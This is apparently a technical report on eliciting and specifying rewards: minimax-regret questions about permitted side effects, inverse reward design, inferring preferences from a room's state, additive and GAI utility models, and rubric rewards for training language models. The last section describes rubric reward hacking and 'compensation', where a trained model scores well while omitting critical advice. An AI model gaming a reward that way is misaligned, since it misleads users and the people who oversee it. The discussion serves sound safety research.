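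The robot may ask the user one question, about at most k features. It chooses the features by minimax regret, comparing each possible question with the best alternative question under the least favourable set of permissions. Suppose that k is 1, that crossing the carpet would save 6 steps and that opening the door alone would save 3. If the robot asks about the carpet and the user refuses, it may have missed the 3 steps saved by the door. If it asks about the door, it may have missed 6 steps, or 3 if the user would have allowed both. The robot asks about the carpet because the most it can miss is then 3 steps rather than 6.

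Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets in random positions. Their algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search in much less time. It also beat a greedy method that adds features to the question step by step. Of the cases they report, the advantage was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. When it could ask about nearly all of them, every method did well.

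The number of plans to compute can still double with each relevant feature. An approximation can make the question less useful, but it cannot make the robot unsafe, because the robot still changes only what it is allowed to change.

The main objection is that permission is all or nothing. A user might accept a dirty carpet if it saved an hour but not if it saved a second. The robot never learns the finite weight this user puts on a clean carpet. The paper discusses finer permissions, such as leaving a door open only if the robot closes it before it finishes, but these greatly increase the number of cases. A designer could instead use the method to identify the relevant features and then elicit weights for those.

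The rule also forbids states in which a feature has changed, even if the robot didn't change it. This causes no difficulty in the example because its dynamics are deterministic. But if a cat may knock over a vase, a robot that must keep the vase upright would have to control the cat, and there may be no safe policy. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, consider machines that start without a safe policy. Their algorithm minimizes the number of side effects it asks about before it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

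### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design*, a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, starts from a complete reward written by a designer. The machine treats this reward as evidence about what the designer wants in the environments they had in mind, not as a definition of the goal. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in those environments is good by the designer's true standards. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer a probability distribution over true rewards.

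Suppose a designer tests a reward on maps with grass and paths but no lava, and gives lava a weight of zero. No policy can enter lava on these maps, so the designer would have been equally likely to write this reward whether lava was harmless or disastrous. The zero therefore leaves the machine as uncertain about lava as it was before. When the machine later finds lava on a new map, it gives extra weight to the worse possibilities in its planning and goes around.

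In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, machines that planned this way mostly avoided the lava, while machines that optimized the stated reward as written crossed it. The method addresses the transfer problem directly, because it identifies which of the designer's numbers had no effect during design.

However, a cautious machine avoids everything unfamiliar, including things that are harmless or useful. Asking the user about lava would resolve this, and the machine can use its uncertainty to choose the question. The method also needs a description of the environments the designer considered. If it wrongly assumes that they included lava, it will treat lava's weight of zero as deliberate. The computation is demanding because judging how likely the designer was to write one reward requires comparing it with the others the designer could have written, each with its own best policy.

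### Inferring preferences from the present state

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, a 2019 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, describes a method that requires neither asking people questions nor a carefully tested reward. When somebody switches on a household robot, people have usually been acting in the house for a long time, so its condition contains evidence about what they care about. If a fragile vase stands in the middle of the shortest route across a room and is still intact, the residents have probably been walking around it.

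For each reward function it considers, the robot calculates how likely people with those preferences would have been to leave the house as it is. It does this by adding up the probabilities of all the past sequences of events that could have led to the present state. Suppose that people who do not care about the vase break it with probability 0.1 each day, that people who do care never break it, and that the robot at first considers both equally likely. Indifferent people would leave the vase intact for 30 days with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04, so if it is still intact then, the robot can be about 96 percent sure that the residents care. After one day, it could be only 53 percent sure.

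In small simulated worlds, Shah and colleagues showed that a robot could learn in this way to avoid breaking a vase that was not included in its stated reward. But the inference depends heavily on knowing roughly how long people have been acting, what they could do and how reliably they pursued their goals. An intact vase in a locked room is weak evidence of anybody's preferences. Even if the robot is confident that the residents care about the vase, it can't tell from this how long a detour the vase is worth, so it may still have to ask them to compare a broken vase with a late delivery.

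## When components interact

Elicitation methods for additive rewards, including those of Regan and Boutilier, search only among rewards that are sums. If the person's preferences contain an interaction between components, the true reward is not a sum, and these methods cannot find it however many questions about weights and local values the person answers. The designer then has to weigh the loss in decision quality that a wrong sum could cause against what a richer model would require.

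### What a wrong sum can cost

Suppose that two servers hold copies of the same file, and that the operator earns 1 at every step when at least one copy is available. Both servers need regular maintenance. With a discount factor of 0.9, two maintenance policies have these occupancies:

| Policy | Both up | One up | Both down | Steps up, per server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 8 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
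| Staggered | 5.8 | 4.2 | 0 | 7.9 |

If a designer gives each server its own reward term, Together scores higher than Staggered under any positive weights, because each server is up slightly longer. If these are the only policies, Together has a max regret of zero from the start, so the system stops without asking the operator anything. But Together's true value is 8 and Staggered's is 10. The reported regret omits this loss of 2 because the adversary can choose only reward functions that are sums of per-server terms.

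The error in the reward limits the size of such losses. Suppose an additive reward is within ε of the true reward r for every state and action. A policy's occupancies add up to 1/(1 − γ), so its value under the additive reward is within ε/(1 − γ) of its true value. The planner may overestimate the policy π that it chooses by this amount and underestimate the best policy π* by the same amount. Therefore

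V(π*, r) − V(π, r) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, the limit is 2. If the reward per step runs from 0 to 1, no policy can have a total discounted reward above 20, so an error of 5 percent in the reward can reduce that total by 10 percent of the maximum. The limit as a share of the maximum is 2ε for any discount factor.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a related bound by Singh and Yee. If a planner's estimates of each state's long-run value are off by at most ε, acting on them loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ).

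For the two servers, the closest sum gives 0.25 when both are down, 0.75 when one is up and 1.25 when both are up. Each value is off by 0.25, so the planner could lose up to 5. A different pair of policies reaches this limit. One policy has both servers up for 5 steps and both down for 5, and the other has exactly one up for all 10 steps. The sum gives both policies a value of 7.5, but their true values are 5 and 10.

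The coin test gives a lower bound on ε. Every sum gives the matched and mixed coins the same expected utility, so if the person's expected utilities for them differ by D, every sum is wrong by at least D/2 for some outcome. For two yes-or-no components, the largest error of the closest sum is exactly D/2.

The designer may not find the closest sum. In the earlier example, a loud prompt lowered the reward by 1 when the person was calm and by 4 when the person was distressed. The closest sum lowers it by 2.5 in both cases and is wrong by 0.75. But a designer who trusts additivity will ask about loudness in only one situation. If the question describes a calm person, the designer records a penalty of 1 and predicts −6 for a loud prompt to a distressed person, instead of the true −9. The other three figures are right. Since adding a constant to every reward changes nothing in a process that never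 ends, this error of 3 is equivalent to an error of 1.5 in each direction, twice that of the closest sum. Asking about both situations would reveal the interaction, and averaging the answers would give the better penalty of 2.5.

If at least one feasible sum is within ε of the true reward, a policy with max regret m loses at most

m + 2ε/(1 − γ)

Asking more questions about weights and local values can reduce m to zero, but reducing the other term requires a better model of the reward.

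### Merging components or recording the interaction

The simplest fix is to merge the interacting variables into one component. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 1995) applies Fishburn's condition to groups of variables, so the person may care about correlations within a group but not between groups.

In their example, a person's utility is 5 when healthy and wealthy, 2 when only healthy, 1 when only wealthy and 0 when neither. Wealth adds 3 for a healthy person and 1 for an ill one. A designer can represent these utilities exactly by treating health and wealth as one component with four values. A third variable, such as leisure, can keep its own term if it does not interact with either.

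If the designer knows what form the interaction takes, adding a variable to represent it often requires fewer numbers than merging the components. The shortfall variable did this for demand and resources in the earlier server model. For the two copies of the file, the new variable would be "at least one copy is available". It needs one weight, and it adds no states to the MDP because the existing variables already determine it.

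The new variable makes local questions harder to ask. If server 2 is down, a designer cannot ask the operator to imagine server 1 coming back up "with everything else the same", because the file would also become available. Some combinations of values are now impossible, so the usual shortcuts for testing additivity may fail. The designer can avoid the problem by asking about whole situations, such as "both up" and "only server 1 up".

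### Generalized additive independence

Sometimes the interacting pairs overlap, and merging them all would produce a very large component. Gonzales and Perny (2004), in *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation*, describe a diner whose choice of starter depends on the main course and whose choice of wine does too, while dessert is a separate matter. The diner's utility can be written as

u = u₁(starter, main) + u₂(main, wine) + u₃(dessert)

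This is an example of *generalized additive independence* (GAI). It is defined like additive independence, except that the groups may share variables. The person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each group the same joint probabilities. Fishburn introduced the condition in 1967 as "interdependent value additivity". Bacchus and Grove gave it its present name and proved that it holds exactly when the utility is a sum of one function per group. Their proof treats each group as a single new variable. When groups overlap, some combinations of values are impossible, since the main course cannot be lamb in one group and beef in another. The proof therefore uses a theorem of Fishburn's that covers sums over such restricted sets.

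The table below compares the models when each part of the meal has four choices. The last column leaves out everything the designer can set arbitrarily.

| Model | Table entries | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate components | 16 | 11 |
| GAI, with groups as above | 36 | 29 |
| Starter, main and wine merged | 68 | 65 |
| No structure | 256 | 254 |

Products of single-variable functions can sometimes represent weaker interactions, but Gonzales and Perny show that they are not always enough. One of their diners prefers red wine to white with lamb or beef but finds them equally good with a vegetable dish, so wine is not even utility independent of food. A single table over food and wine together can represent these preferences.

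A designer can find the groups using a condition that Bacchus and Grove call *conditional additive independence*. Starter and wine satisfy it if they are additively independent whenever the rest of the meal is fixed. The designer can apply the coin test to starter and wine with lamb as the main course, then again with beef. If the diner is indifferent every time, no term needs to contain both starter and wine.

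Bacchus and Grove turn these results into a graph, with a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that fail the test. Each set of points that are all joined to one another gets its own term, unless it is part of a larger such set. For the meal, the lines join starter to main and main to wine, which gives the three terms above.

The graph can miss some structure. If starter, main and wine interact in every pair but have no three-way interaction, three tables of 16 entries are enough. But the graph is a complete triangle, which suggests one table of 64. Bacchus and Grove doubt that a designer could realistically test for GAI directly, so the simpler pairwise tests remain useful.

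With a GAI reward, the value of a policy depends on how often each combination of component values occurs within each group, rather than on how often each component takes each value. The policy's value is still linear in the unknown rewards, so the planner can compute minimax regret in the same way as for an additive reward.

### Asking about overlapping terms

Eliciting a GAI reward is harder because the terms are not unique. Braziunas and Boutilier illustrate this in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* with numbers that fit the meal example. Suppose u₁ gives 10 to soup with lamb and 5 to soup with beef. The designer can subtract 5 from every entry for lamb in u₁ and add 5 to every entry for beef, then make the opposite changes in u₂. Every complete meal keeps its utility, but u₁ now gives 5 to soup with lamb and 10 to soup with beef. The entries of u₁ alone therefore do not show which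 combination the diner prefers, and a question about them has no definite answer until the wine is fixed.

The strength of a preference can change even when the order of preference stays the same. In an example by Gonzales and Perny, a variable has a best, a middle and a worst value, in the same order in every situation. A standard gamble places the middle value at 0.505, 0.467 or 0.519, depending on the value of a neighbouring variable. These numbers are close because the variable's own term runs from 0 to 1,000, while the term it shares with its neighbour never exceeds 100. With the shared term alone, they would be 0.67, 0 and 0.83.

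Gonzales and Perny conclude that the designer should describe every outcome completely, but their questions vary only a few variables at a time, which keeps the comparisons fairly simple. The procedure starts with a group that shares variables with only one other group, determines its whole table, and then moves on to the next group. This works when the groups form a tree. If four variables interact in a ring, the designer has to combine the four pairs into two groups of three. With four values per variable, the tables then have 128 entries instead of 64, although the designer can calculate some answers from earlier ones.

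Braziunas and Boutilier object that people cannot compare complete outcomes with many variables. They prove that it is enough to fix the *conditioning set* of a group, which contains every outside variable that shares a term with a variable in the group. For starter and main, the conditioning set is just the wine. A designer could ask:

*The wine is the house red. Would you prefer soup followed by lamb, or a draw that gives you your favourite starter and main course with probability 0.7 and your least favourite otherwise?*

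The diner can ignore dessert because it contributes the same amount either way. This answers Gonzales and Perny's concern about incomplete descriptions, provided each conditioning set is small. If one variable interacted with twenty others, a "local" question about it would have to mention all twenty.

The designer fixes the conditioning set at the values of a reference outcome, which also removes the ambiguity in the terms. Leaving dessert aside, let s°, m° and w° be the reference starter, main course and wine. Then

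u(s, m, w) = u(s, m, w°) + u(s°, m, w) − u(s°, m, w°)

Every term on the right is the utility of an actual meal. Suppose the reference starter is bread and the reference wine is the house red. If the diner values soup with lamb and red at 0.7, bread with lamb and white at 0.5, and bread with lamb and red at 0.6, then soup with lamb and white must be worth 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.6, so the diner does not have to consider that meal.

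As in an additive model, the designer has to combine the local scales. This takes two questions per group about complete outcomes, or six for the meal. Braziunas and Boutilier warn that skipping these questions risks severely misrepresenting the person's preferences.

*Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* tested its methods on a car-rental problem with 26 variables and about 62 billion possible cars. The model has 13 overlapping groups of at most five variables and 378 parameters. The system was given how the groups compared and chose local questions by their expected benefit. Fifty of these questions cut the loss from an imperfect recommendation by at least half, while 100 randomly chosen questions cut it by at most 20 percent.

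Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) used GAI structure in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* to make minimax regret practical to compute for problems of this kind. Braziunas and Boutilier then added questions with sound semantics in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*. In the car-rental problem, every strategy that included local bound queries reduced minimax regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Regret fell similarly sharply for a database of 186 apartments, modeled with five groups and 156 parameters. Simple comparisons between local outcomes were very effective for the first ten or so questions but less effective when used alone. Only strategies that also included questions about complete outcomes reduced regret to zero.

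Forty questions for 378 parameters is encouraging, and each computation took about a second. But the users were simulated, with utilities drawn at random from a GAI model whose groups the system already knew. The experiments do not show how many questions are needed to find the groups, or how much an additive model would have lost with real users. They also involved a single choice of car or apartment rather than a policy.

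### The case for using a sum anyway

An additive model has fewer parameters than a GAI model, so a short interview can determine them more precisely. Suppose that after 30 questions the max regret is 0.5 under an additive model and 2 under a GAI model. If ignoring interactions adds at most 1 to the regret, the additive model still gives the better guarantee, 1.5 compared with 2.

There is also an empirical argument for simple sums. In the 1970s, the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that linear models often predict outcomes such as students' grades better than expert judges do, even when every variable has the same weight. Because such simple models predict so well, interactions may seem hardly worth eliciting.

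This evidence transfers poorly to planning, because a sum can fit well on average and still mislead a planner. Suppose the true reward is xy, where x and y each vary between 0 and 1. If all combinations are equally common, the sum x/2 + y/2 − 1/4 has a correlation of about 0.93 with the true reward. One policy always keeps x at 1 and y at 0, while another spends half its time with both at 1 and half with both at 0. The sum gives both policies 0.25 per step, but under the true reward the first earns nothing and the second earns 0.5. Unlike a predictor, a planner chooses which situations occur, and it may choose those in which the sum is most wrong.

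There is less evidence about real preferences. After the apartment study described earlier, Boutilier was doubtful about both additive models and the effort of eliciting richer ones. Braziunas and Boutilier suggest that most realistic problems lie between a simple sum and no structure. The bound on the loss depends on how large the interactions are, and neither opinion includes an estimate of that.

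A designer can also include a suspected interaction in the feasible reward set without asking about it. Suppose each server is worth 1 when it is the only one up, and having both up is worth 2 + k, where k lies between −1 and 0. At k = 0 the reward is a sum, and at k = −1 the second server adds nothing. Together is worth 16 + 8k and Staggered 15.8 + 5.8k. Together's max regret is now 2 instead of zero, and Staggered's is only 0.2. The planner can choose Staggered without asking the operator, or ask about k if a possible loss of 0.2 is too much.

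This approach is practical when only a few pairs of components are suspected of interacting. Ten components form 45 pairs, and each uncertain interaction adds a dimension to the feasible set, which can greatly increase the number of nondominated policies.

### Rubrics for training language models

Developers of language models now use weighted sums to reward answers that no program can simply mark right or wrong. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt comes with a *rubric*, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria. Under *explicit aggregation*, another language model judges the answer on each criterion separately, and the reward is the normalised weighted sum of the results. Under *implicit aggregation*, the judging model receives the whole list, with a rough indication of each criterion's importance, and gives one overall score.

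A rubric that adds up the weights of the criteria an answer meets is an additive reward with yes-or-no components. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives a weight of 5 to advising emergency care and a weight of 1 to each of five minor criteria, such as a clear layout. An answer that meets all the minor criteria but omits the advice scores 5/10, the same as an answer that gives the advice but meets none of the minor criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls it *compensation* when an answer makes up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones.

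A larger weight solves only part of the problem. With a weight of 20 for the advice, the two answers score 0.2 and 0.8. But the training method in that paper, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If none of the sampled answers mentions emergency care, the weight of 20 doesn't affect their ranking, and the minor criteria alone determine what the model learns.

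*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also considers *conjunctive grouping*, which scores several criteria as one item that counts only if all of them hold. In this report's terms, it merges the criteria into one component and gives zero reward to every combination except the one in which all of them hold. An answer then can't make up for failing one criterion in the group by meeting the others. But an answer that meets four of five criteria scores no better than one that meets none, so training may get less guidance from partial progress.

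How a formula treats faults can also make components interact. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an answer credit for each fault it avoids. The formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtracts a penalty for each fault and raises any negative total to 0. For a given rubric, the two formulas rank answers identically until a total falls below 0. Below 0, another fault doesn't lower the reward under the second formula, so the reward is no longer a sum.

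Comparing explicit with implicit aggregation is a weak test of additivity. If training on the overall score worked better, the judge might have recognised an interaction, but it might also have used better weights or noticed a quality that no criterion mentioned. If it worked worse, the judge might have been inconsistent. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses a cleaner design that keeps the criteria and the training method fixed and changes only how the criteria are combined. Its comparison between separate and grouped criteria bears most directly on additivity, because a judge scoring the whole checklist at once may also reach different verdicts on the individual criteria.
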